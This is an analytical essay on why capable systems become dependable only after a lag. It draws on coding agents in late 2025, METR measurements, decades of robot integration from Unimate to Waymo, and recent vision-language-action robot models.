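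The two explanations predict different histories. If a part was missing, the system should have been nearly useless beforehand, most failures should have had the same cause, and something new should have become available just before the system started working. If gradual improvement crossed a threshold, earlier versions should have worked some of the time and failed in many different ways. The distinction is less clear when the "missing" part already existed but worked poorly.

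### Coding agents in November 2025

Coding agents are a good test because most of the parts were already in place. Claude Code was nine months old when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he had not been using it every day, because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster. With Opus 4.5, the default result was "generally the right thing". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex that month. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), Willison describes the new models as incremental improvements that happened to cross an "invisible line".

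Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, changed his mind more sharply. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes him complaining on a podcast published on 17 October 2025 that "the models are not there" and that the industry was pretending they were. He used agents for some kinds of code but still preferred autocomplete, in which a model only continues what the programmer is typing. In late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available over roughly the past year.

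The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that Karpathy later dated the change to December, when agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". He could now take on projects that had not been worth the effort before. In his December post, however, he put much of the blame on his own lack of skill with existing tools, and a better model alone would not explain that.

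Other accounts also place the change some time after the model's release. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* calls it odd that Claude Code seemed to improve weeks after Anthropic had added Opus 4.5, and suggests that a small product change may have been responsible. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, Claude Code did no better than a simple scaffold with the same model, so a product change is unlikely to be the main cause for unsupervised work. *November Inflection* (2026) offers a more ordinary reason, that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models.

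Old habits may also have caused some of the delay. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and so has an interest in praising it, wrote that he sometimes began a problem by hand before remembering that Claude could probably solve it. He thought new colleagues often used the model best because they had no memory of older models' limits.

Gradual improvement explains this history better than a missing part does. Coding agents were already useful to some people before November. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer estimates that they helped with 20% of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% after a second improvement in December and January. The main change in November was a better version of the model rather than a new kind of component, and in the threshold example above, a better model is enough to make the system start working.

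Willison has since named two more turning points. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 could pursue a goal with whatever tools it had until it succeeded, and by that autumn newer models had become good at 3D modelling and games. Steadily improving models would produce apparent jumps like these, each in a different kind of work, as they crossed one threshold after another.

Another commenter on the forum post argued that agents could not replace programmers until they could keep track of a whole codebase and operate any software on a computer. In the meantime, people would have to supply the context and connect the pieces.

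### Did ability jump, or only usefulness?

Many programmers found AI much more useful in November 2025, but the measurements give little reason to think that its ability also jumped then. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. This acceleration seems to have begun well before November 2025. One reader of *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* had an AI model run a statistical test for changes in the trend. The test found a change at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to five, but none later. This was a quick check, and a change near the end of the data would have been hard to detect.

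The largest apparent jump came after the one programmers noticed. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The older seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it, so even this jump could be ordinary progress.

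Ordinary progress would have been enough to make agents worth using. With a five-month doubling time, horizons grow about 3.5-fold in nine months. Assuming a constant failure rate, a job that Claude Code completed 20% of the time at its launch in February would have succeeded 63% of the time by late November, just past the break-even point in the invented example. Somebody who gave up on it in February and tried again in late November would have seen nine months of progress all at once. But this trend adds at most about five percentage points in a single month. Anyone who used agents constantly and still saw a leap in November probably saw more than the trend alone can explain, perhaps because new models arrive every few months and so improvements come in steps.

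Measurements of programmers' speed should reflect usefulness more closely, but they are much weaker evidence. METR's study of early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

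| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 developers from the original study, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The sample was also skewed, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) thinks the true gain is probably larger but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

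*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and supports METR's suspicion about the missing tasks. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly withheld tasks like these, the experiment missed some of the largest gains. But even perfect data of this kind would not establish what happened in November, because the experiment compared AI with no AI, and the tools improved while it was running.

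A better test would give people different models for the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot of such a test, in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and the model before it would show how much of the change in November came from the model and how much from people finally trying it properly.

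## Why did it take decades to turn robot parts into useful robots?

A robot has to keep working while its parts wear out, the lighting changes and people do unexpected things. Its builders can only test this by running it in the real world, which is slow. In the four cases below, builders reached a first demonstration within about seven years of having the main parts or a design for combining them, but dependable use took at least twelve years in the cases that achieved it.

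| System | Clock starts | First demonstration | Dependable use | Lag to first demonstration | Lag to dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimate, a factory arm | Patent application, December 1954 | At General Motors, 1961 | Between 1966 and 1970 | About 7 years | 12 to 16 years |
| Shakey, a research robot | Project begins, 1966 | About 1969 | Never | About 3 years | None |
| Warehouse picking | Cheap depth cameras, November 2010 | Amazon's contest, May 2015 | For some goods only | Under 5 years | Open |
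| Self-driving car | First DARPA race, March 2004 | Second race, October 2005 | City streets, from October 2020; freeways, not yet | 19 months | Over 16 years |

The start dates are debatable. Unimate's date is early, because some of the parts in the patent were not yet good enough. The entrants in the first race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already had laser scanners, satellite positioning and computers. But later cars also used neural networks to recognise objects, and these improved greatly after 2012. If those networks were necessary, the lag to dependable use on city streets falls to about eight years.

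### A factory arm that could not see

George Devol's patent described an arm that would move objects between recorded positions. An operator moved the arm through a job once, a magnetic drum stored the positions, and the arm repeated them. Devol and Joseph Engelberger founded Unimation to build it. According to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*, parts on sale in the late 1950s were inadequate, including the digital encoders that measured the positions of the arm's joints, so Unimation designed and machined almost every part itself.

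Assembly Magazine puts the development cost at $5 million and the price of the first robot at $25,000. Unimation would have had to sell 200 robots at that price to recover the development cost, even if they had cost nothing to make. The first robot went to a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, where it unloaded hot metal parts from a die-casting machine. Full production began only in 1966, after years of field tests. Assembly Magazine reports that General Motors had a welding line with 28 robots by 1970. Unimation made its first profit in 1975.

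The arm still broke down fairly often. *Designing robots for industrial environments* (1975) calculated that the design could average 400 hours between failures and be available 98% of the time, which allows about eight hours for each repair. Robot makers now aim for at least 16,000 hours of operation, according to *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020). But 400 hours was good enough for a factory with mechanics on site. *Unimates at Work* (Lamb, 1975) reported more than three million hours of use.

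Unimate became useful without vision or planning. A die-casting machine delivers each part to the same place, so an arm that repeats its movements accurately can pick it up. General Motors had, in effect, already removed most of the variation that later robots couldn't handle.

### How one error spoiled the next step

In 1966, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute began work on Shakey, a wheeled robot that had to find things for itself. It had a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and a radio link connected it to a room-sized computer. It operated in a few evenly lit rooms containing large, plain blocks.

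In the later version, of about 1971, the software worked roughly as follows:

1. The computer kept a model of the world as a list of logical statements, such as which room each block was in, together with the estimated positions of the robot and the blocks.
2. A person gave the robot a goal, such as moving a block to another room.
3. A planning program called STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. It knew what each action required and what it would change.
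4. A second program carried out the plan by calling routines such as "go through the door", which in turn called simple movements such as rolling and turning.
5. The movements updated the robot's estimated position in the model, and the camera could correct it.

All of these programs depended on the model, so an error in it affected every later step. The robot estimated its position from how far its wheels had turned. If a wheel slipped and left the robot pointing 3 degrees off course, it would be about 21 cm to one side of its intended path after driving 4 metres. The camera measured a block's position relative to the robot, so the model would put the block in the wrong place as well. The planner could then produce a logical plan that failed because the block was somewhere else.

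The researchers dealt with this in two ways. Shakey kept an estimate of how wrong its position might be, and when the estimate got too large, it looked for a known landmark, such as the corner of a room. The program that carried out the plan also checked after each action whether the rest of the plan still made sense, and could repeat or skip steps. But this check used the model, so it could miss an error that no sensor had detected. Funding ended in 1972, and nobody used Shakey for practical work.

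Stanley, the Stanford University car that won the second DARPA race, had a similar problem at much higher speed. It ran about 30 programs at once. One estimated the car's position and tilt from satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel measurements. Another used that estimate to place readings from five laser scanners on a map, and marked each patch of ground as safe, blocked or unknown. A planner chose a path across the safe ground, and a controller worked the steering, throttle and brakes.

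A small error in the car's estimate of its tilt could create a false obstacle. If the estimate was off by half a degree, the ground 20 metres ahead would appear about 17 cm too high or too low. When a later scan placed the same ground at its true height, the map would show a step roughly as high as a kerb. The car would then swerve on an empty road, even though the laser had measured the distance correctly and the planner had responded correctly to the map.

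Stanford's team allowed for this by making the mapping program treat height differences as less reliable when the scans were taken further apart in time, because the tilt estimate had more time to drift. To set the size of this allowance, the team had a person drive the car while the software counted any ground the wheels crossed as an example of safe ground.

The camera system depended on the lasers too. The lasers marked safe ground just ahead of the car, and the camera system learned what that ground looked like and searched for similar ground further away. A laser error could therefore cause the camera system to misidentify safe ground. The team limited the damage by using the camera system to slow the car down but not to steer it.

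In 2005, a self-driving car called Stanley finished DARPA's desert course of about 132 miles in under seven hours. In the first race, 19 months earlier, the best car had covered only about 7 miles. But DARPA had closed the course to ordinary traffic and given each car a detailed list of points to follow. It added traffic in 2007, in a race through the streets of a disused air base. Six cars finished, including two that had bumped into each other during the race.

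### Twelve items in twenty minutes

Amazon's first picking contest, held in Seattle in 2015, tested whether robotics researchers could combine parts that many of them had worked on for years. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a warehouse shelf without human help. The teams knew in advance which 25 products might appear. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the results and a survey of 25 of the 26 teams.

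The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. MIT came second with seven correct items. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct items out of a possible 312, and about half the teams scored no points. The best robot handled about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate. A person doing a harder version of the job sorts about 400 an hour with very few errors.

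The survey asked the teams to rank six kinds of difficulty, with a higher score meaning harder:

| Difficulty | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perception | 4.52 |
| Grasping | 4.36 |
| Planning and control | 3.75 |
| Mechanical design | 3.36 |
| Coordinating the team | 2.54 |
| Dynamics | 2.48 |

The top two, perception and grasping, are too close for their order to mean much. The answers about integration were clearer. Of the 25 teams, 21 (84%) agreed that perception needs to be better integrated with motion planning, which finds a collision-free path for the arm. Seventeen teams agreed that motion planning should be better integrated with reactive planning, which adjusts movements in response to sensor data.

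Team A.R.'s failure shows why this took so long. Its robot had looked very promising in warm-ups, but in the official attempt the glue bottle was in the lower left part of the shelf, an arrangement the team had never met in testing. The planner chose a movement that was fine for the robot's arm but wound the vacuum hose around it, because the planner had not properly taken the hose into account. Other teams lost because they had changed software at the last minute or left the shelf's raised edge out of their models. Duke University's team had to tape an umbrella to its robot to keep the hall's lights out of its cameras.

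The winners avoided some of these problems by making the system simpler. Their robot used suction, so it only had to find one accessible surface rather than places for several fingers. It did no motion planning and switched between simple movements when its camera, pressure sensor or force sensors detected a change, so a small error in the estimated position mattered less. This worked partly because Amazon had packed the shelves lightly. Correll and colleagues expected tightly packed shelves to require different methods, since a robot would have to push other items aside.

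The products also varied. Some rubber ducks arrived in plastic bags and others did not, which greatly affected how well the robots recognised them. The organisers let teams choose which version to use, but a warehouse would have to handle both. Amazon presented a robot called Vulcan in May 2025, ten years after the contest. It could pick and store about three quarters of the types of item in Amazon's warehouses and ask a person to handle the rest.

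### Paying four times the robot's price to install it

In factories, integration is a large and separate expense. Sanneman and colleagues interviewed staff at nine organisations in Germany, France and Italy: four robot makers, two research institutes and three manufacturers that use robots. A large company that makes and installs robots said that robots were now inexpensive, but that integration cost four to five times as much as the robot. At that ratio, a €30,000 arm needs another €120,000 to €150,000 of work before it is useful. This is one company's estimate, and the ratio presumably varies a lot between jobs, but most of the other organisations also complained about the time and cost of integration.

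The expense continues after installation. When manufacturers make a small change to the production line, they often have to call the installers back. One carmaker said it was often cheaper to throw away all the robots from an old line than to reuse them. Another manufacturer said automation made sense only for products it would make in large numbers, because setting up a line took so long.

Some of this cost comes from incompatible equipment. One robot maker counted 17 to 20 communication protocols in use across the industry. Factories also keep machines for 15 or 20 years, so new software has to work with old equipment. Customers would like standard controls, but robot makers have little reason to provide them, because robot arms are now much alike and the controls are one of the few remaining differences between companies' products.

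Safety also depends on the whole system. Almost all of one manufacturer's robots were arms designed to be safe near people, but it kept them behind clear plastic screens because they were handling sharp parts.

The best-known attempt at a shared foundation is the Robot Operating System, or ROS. Despite the name, it is free software that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A camera program can publish its images under a name, and any other program can subscribe to that name to receive them. A laboratory can therefore replace its camera or try somebody else's planning program without rewriting the rest of its software. Willow Garage, a robotics company in California, developed ROS from 2007, and researchers around the world added programs for common tasks.

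Shared software made a first demonstration much easier. Correll and colleagues write that building a picking system in months would have been unthinkable without good shared tools, many of them open source. Of the 25 teams building such systems, 11 used MoveIt!, a motion planning package built on ROS, but none of those 11 finished in the top three. Such packages helped teams start quickly but were hard to modify internally. They assumed that the exact position of everything was known, and they did not let the robot push against the shelf on purpose. Writing everything from scratch was no better, because some teams that did so ran out of time to make their programs robust.

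ROS also did not ensure that the information in a message was correct. Two programs can agree on how to describe a block's position even when that position is wrong by 21 cm. The carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' study said ROS was not yet robust enough for industrial use and that maintenance staff would need training to work with it. The company hoped the next version, ROS 2, would be more suitable. The interviews date from around 2019, so this may have changed since.

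### Why robots are slow to test

Unlike a chess program's games against itself, a robot's trials happen in real time, and somebody often has to put everything back in place afterwards.

Suppose a company wants evidence that its picking robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A robot that fails exactly that often would get through 3,000 attempts without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so 3,000 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence. At 30 picks an hour, the test takes 100 hours. If the robot fails once, the company has to test for longer or fix the problem and start again. It also has to start again after any large change to the software. Ten robots could finish the test in ten hours, but the company would have to buy and maintain all of them.

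Simulation is much cheaper than testing on real robots, and robot builders use it heavily. But a simulator only includes what its programmers thought to put in. No number of planner runs in a simulator without a hose would have shown Team A.R. the hose wrapping around the arm.

Even after a robot has been tested, its joints loosen with wear and its suction cups get dirty. Its surroundings change too. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that a whole vision system would often break down when a supplier altered a part or the factory lighting changed slightly. A system that works in one building therefore needs at least some new testing in another.

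Rare, dangerous events are the hardest to test. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as for the picking robot, a self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more than one per 100 million miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. At that rate, its California fleet would need more than two years to drive 300 million miles, and the company would have changed the software many times by then.

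Minor accidents provide evidence sooner. In the same three months, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, counting any contact however slight. That is 6 per million miles, down from about 10 the previous quarter. But a low rate of minor collisions does not show how a car will behave in situations it has rarely encountered.

### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, grew out of a project that Google started in 2009 with engineers from the DARPA races.

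| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns's self-driving car runs on a freeway near Munich |
| March 2004 | No car finishes the first DARPA race |
| October 2005 | Five cars finish the second |
| November 2007 | Six cars finish a race with traffic |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix |
| May to July 2026 | Waymo stops driving on freeways after safety incidents, then resumes |
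| September 2026 | Waymo gives 1.53 million rides in California, its record for a month |
| November 2026 | California bans Waymo from freeways, and the company stops using them everywhere |

Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly in 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14 cities in September, and by November it was in 15. Passengers can rely on a car with nobody at the wheel to drive them, so robotaxis on city streets meet the test of dependable use fairly well.

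Self-driving cars still have trouble on freeways, even though they could already handle them in demonstrations in 1987. Freeways look easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians or crossings. California's ban on Waymo cars on freeways took effect on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. This was the second halt in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

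Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. No one had reported injuries or collisions from these, and Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

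A software update may also fail to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the violations happened afterwards.

### Rodney Brooks and his strict definitions

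Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies include one that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, thinks such delays are normal. In mid-2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, distinguished four processes that people often confuse:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can spread very fast. Advertisements for AI agents went from absent to nearly universal on San Francisco's buses in about a year.
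- Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use.

He gives no separate figure for the lag from a working demonstration to a dependable product, which falls between his first and third time scales. He uses self-driving cars to illustrate slow adoption of hardware, starting from Dickmanns's car in 1987. But for most of the years since, there was no product to adopt, so his example is mainly evidence of slow integration. His time scales are also rules of thumb from a long career, not averages from a data set.

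On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up "pretty well" but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic. He had expected AI's next big idea to come no earlier than 2023, which fits the arrival of language models, but he admits that he had no idea what it would be.

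Many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These fail only if the event happens sooner, so a forecaster who expects slow progress can often be right by naming late dates. His predictions that something would happen by a certain year are harder to get right, and some look likely to fail. For example, he expected a major city to reserve a large area for driverless cars by about 2031, and now says that date is in grave danger.

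The main objection to Brooks's record is that he defines success strictly. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many Waymo passengers would say they already use such a service. Brooks disagrees because people help the cars. Workers answer passengers' calls and send the cars instructions, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He also describes a ride on which a Waymo car dropped him somewhere other than his house, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

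He has relaxed his definition for one prediction, that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts taxis that get remote help, but not those with a safety driver in the front seat. Waymo would have to expand from 15 cities to 50 by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong, so the forecast looks safe even under the looser definition.

Brooks has an interest in this argument, since he compares Waymo unfavourably with warehouse robots from his own company, Robust AI. Those robots have no remote operators, but they work among people who can take hold of them and redirect them, whereas a taxi has to handle public streets.

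Hubbard reports that the cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That averages 73 an hour across the state, which a fairly small staff could probably handle if the stops were short and evenly spread.

Requests for human help are not always evenly spread over time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that some waited a long time for a reply and blocked the streets. Waymo paused its service in the area and afterwards began updating the cars to make more decisions without human help.

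## Have pretrained models shortened the lag in robotics?

Pretrained models have cut the time to a first robot demonstration from years to months. By early 2026, robots using these models were doing paid work, less than three years after the first model of the kind that now dominates the field. But people were still on call to step in remotely when a robot got stuck.

A pretrained model learns from a large collection of text, pictures or video before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Builders have used such models in robots in two ways. One is to have a language model choose among skills the robot already has. The other is to train a single network, called a vision-language-action model, that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly.

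### Choosing from a list of skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google system for a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had learned a set of short skills, each with a description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the can". When a person says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the system works as follows:

1. The language model scores each description on the list by how likely it is to be the right next step.
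2. A second network, called a value function, takes the camera image and estimates each skill's chance of success at that moment.
3. The software multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.
4. It adds that skill to the text and repeats the process until the highest-scoring choice is "done".

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. If no sponge is in view, the value function might give the first 0.1 and the second 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge. A language model's unrestricted answer might have included a vacuum cleaner, which this robot could not use.

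Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence of actions 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The robot planned almost as well in the new room, but its movements failed more often. The gap between planning and completion was widest in a smaller test with drawers, where the robot planned all 21 requests correctly but completed a third of them.

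The language model was easy to replace. The robot completed 61% of the instructions in the mock kitchen with an older model, FLAN, and 74% with PaLM. Builders who use this method can therefore benefit from a better language model almost immediately, within the limits of the robot's skills.

### From a picture to a row of numbers

SayCan's language model did not generate the robot's movements. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues had models do this by writing movements as text. They took two existing models that could answer questions about pictures, PaLM-E and PaLI-X, and trained them further on a mixture of web material and robot demonstrations. The demonstrations represented each arm movement as a short row of whole numbers.

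The training examples for one version also included a written plan. One example pairs the instruction "I'm hungry" with the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" and the numbers 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first number is a flag for whether to stop. The next three set how far the hand moves in each direction, the three after that set how far it turns, and the last sets the gripper. The last seven numbers each have 256 possible values, with the smallest movements near 128. After training, the model generates a row like this itself, ordinary software turns it into motion, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version completed one to three cycles a second and was so big that it had to run in a data centre and send its commands over a network.

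Unlike Shakey, which planned from a stored record of where everything was, RT-2 works from a new picture each time, so old position errors have much less chance to build up. The drawback is that a robot using only the current view may not be able to tell whether it has already salted the soup. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most such models still have this limitation.

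In about 6,000 trials run by Brohan and colleagues, RT-2 did about as well on familiar tasks as RT-1, a much smaller model that learned from the same robot data. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, according to Google's *Speaking robot*. Pretraining was essential, because a version trained from scratch did very poorly. But the robot learned no new movements from the web material. It could put an apple on a picture of the number 3, which nobody had demonstrated, only because it had already learned to pick things up and put them down.

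Newer systems often combine the two methods. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, while a fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

### Months from model to robot

| System | Pretrained model | Robot result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, first version | FLAN, September 2021 | April 2022 | 7 months |
| SayCan, second version | PaLM, April 2022 | August 2022 | 4 months |
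| RT-2 | PaLM-E, March 2023, and PaLI-X, May 2023 | July 2023 | 2 to 4 months |
| π0.7 | Gemma 3, March 2025 | April 2026 | 13 months |

The dates of the two SayCan versions come from *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics SayCan update* (2022). Google made all the models in the first three rows and could have started building on them before publishing them, so the true lags may be somewhat longer.

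These lags are short partly because Google already had the robot data. RT-2's demonstrations came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen for 17 months. If Google had only started collecting them when PaLI-X appeared, the lag would have been at least 17 months instead of two. A language model good enough for SayCan may also have existed earlier than the table suggests. Ahn and colleagues released a simple tabletop version of SayCan that used GPT-3, which was then about two years old.

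The last row is different because Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, sees its training recipe as more important than the language model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers the recipe decisive, and that π0.7 joins Gemma 3, a free Google model, to a smaller network that produces the movements. The 13 months therefore include a lot of work on data and training.

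### What the newest robots can do

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models to serve paying customers. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of working time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. Adding Weave's data to the model's pretraining halved the number of times the company's remote staff had to intervene.

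Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a harder test of adaptability. A pair of heavy industrial arms folded T-shirts although the company had no data of those arms folding laundry. They succeeded as often as skilled human operators who were using those arms to fold T-shirts for the first time. But when someone asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made several false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

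Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran the most informative test in unfamiliar homes. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Figure tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes the robots had never entered. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The same design without pretraining on human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology desk, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, make a bed properly, or fold a towel and put it in a basket, depending on the chore. Partial success counted as failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. However, Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. If the chores were equally hard and success at one did not affect the others, the robot would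 complete all three about 18% of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reasonably sees a "substantial gap" between this performance and dependable housework.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, with success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier system's (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A 100% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 100%.

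DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, picked metal brackets out of loose bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. A second model kept track of the overall job, much as SayCan's language model did. DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted. If each trial was one bracket, the robot would have about an even chance of sorting 17 in a row without a mistake.

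| System | Job | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, 2022 | Requests in a real office kitchen | 101 | 60% |
| RT-2, 2023 | Tasks with new objects, backgrounds or rooms | Part of about 6,000 | 62% |
| π0.6 at Ultra, February 2026 | Packing real orders | One full shift | 96.4% autonomy |
| Helix 2.5, September 2026 | Three chores in 30 new homes | 420 | 56% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sorting parts on car production lines | Not disclosed | 96% |

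Making a bed is far harder than moving a can, so the similar percentages for RT-2 and Helix 2.5 do not mean that progress stopped. In the table, robots do much better at one repeated job than at several jobs in unfamiliar homes.

A success rate also leaves out what happens after a failure. *Habilis-β* (2026) argues that testing a robot once from a carefully prepared starting position hides the small errors that accumulate when it repeats a job. The paper proposes that tests also count how often someone has to help during a long run. By that measure, Ultra's full shift is more useful evidence than a higher score from short trials.

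### Humanoids with jobs

Humanoid robots are selling quickly. The news site HumanoidMegaHub cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 so far that year. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, where a robot may not have to handle anything. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms.

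Factory and warehouse work is at an earlier stage. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that Figure's previous robots helped to build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant, and that 40 of the newer model have since started work there. Between the two models, Figure had to redesign the forearm and wrist electronics to make them more reliable. Unimate's builders faced similar problems. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed.

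Machines without legs may reach unsupervised work first. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows an unoccupied wheel loader filling a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah, though someone may have been watching remotely.

### Missing parts or unfinished work?

Supporters of general models expect these models to replace most of the work of joining a robot's parts by hand. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, two Physical Intelligence researchers argue that a single network that turns images directly into movements learns better than a chain of separate programs. Ultra writes that its robots now improve with more data rather than more engineering time, and can start useful work within hours of arriving.

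There is some evidence that pretrained models have shortened the lag. The company Almond got its robot to smooth the edges of a part after four days of work with Physical Intelligence's newest models. Figure's Helix 2.5 needed no new data in the 30 homes, whereas the company's previous model had to learn from data collected on site. Faster setup matters because installation can cost several times as much as the robot. But developers still have integration work to do for each new job, though it requires less programming. They have to collect demonstrations, train the model, test it and use the failures to decide what to collect next.

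Rodney Brooks, who expects new technology to take much longer, predicts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also predicts that walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues instead that the biggest challenge is doing even simple tasks in new places, rather than dexterity.

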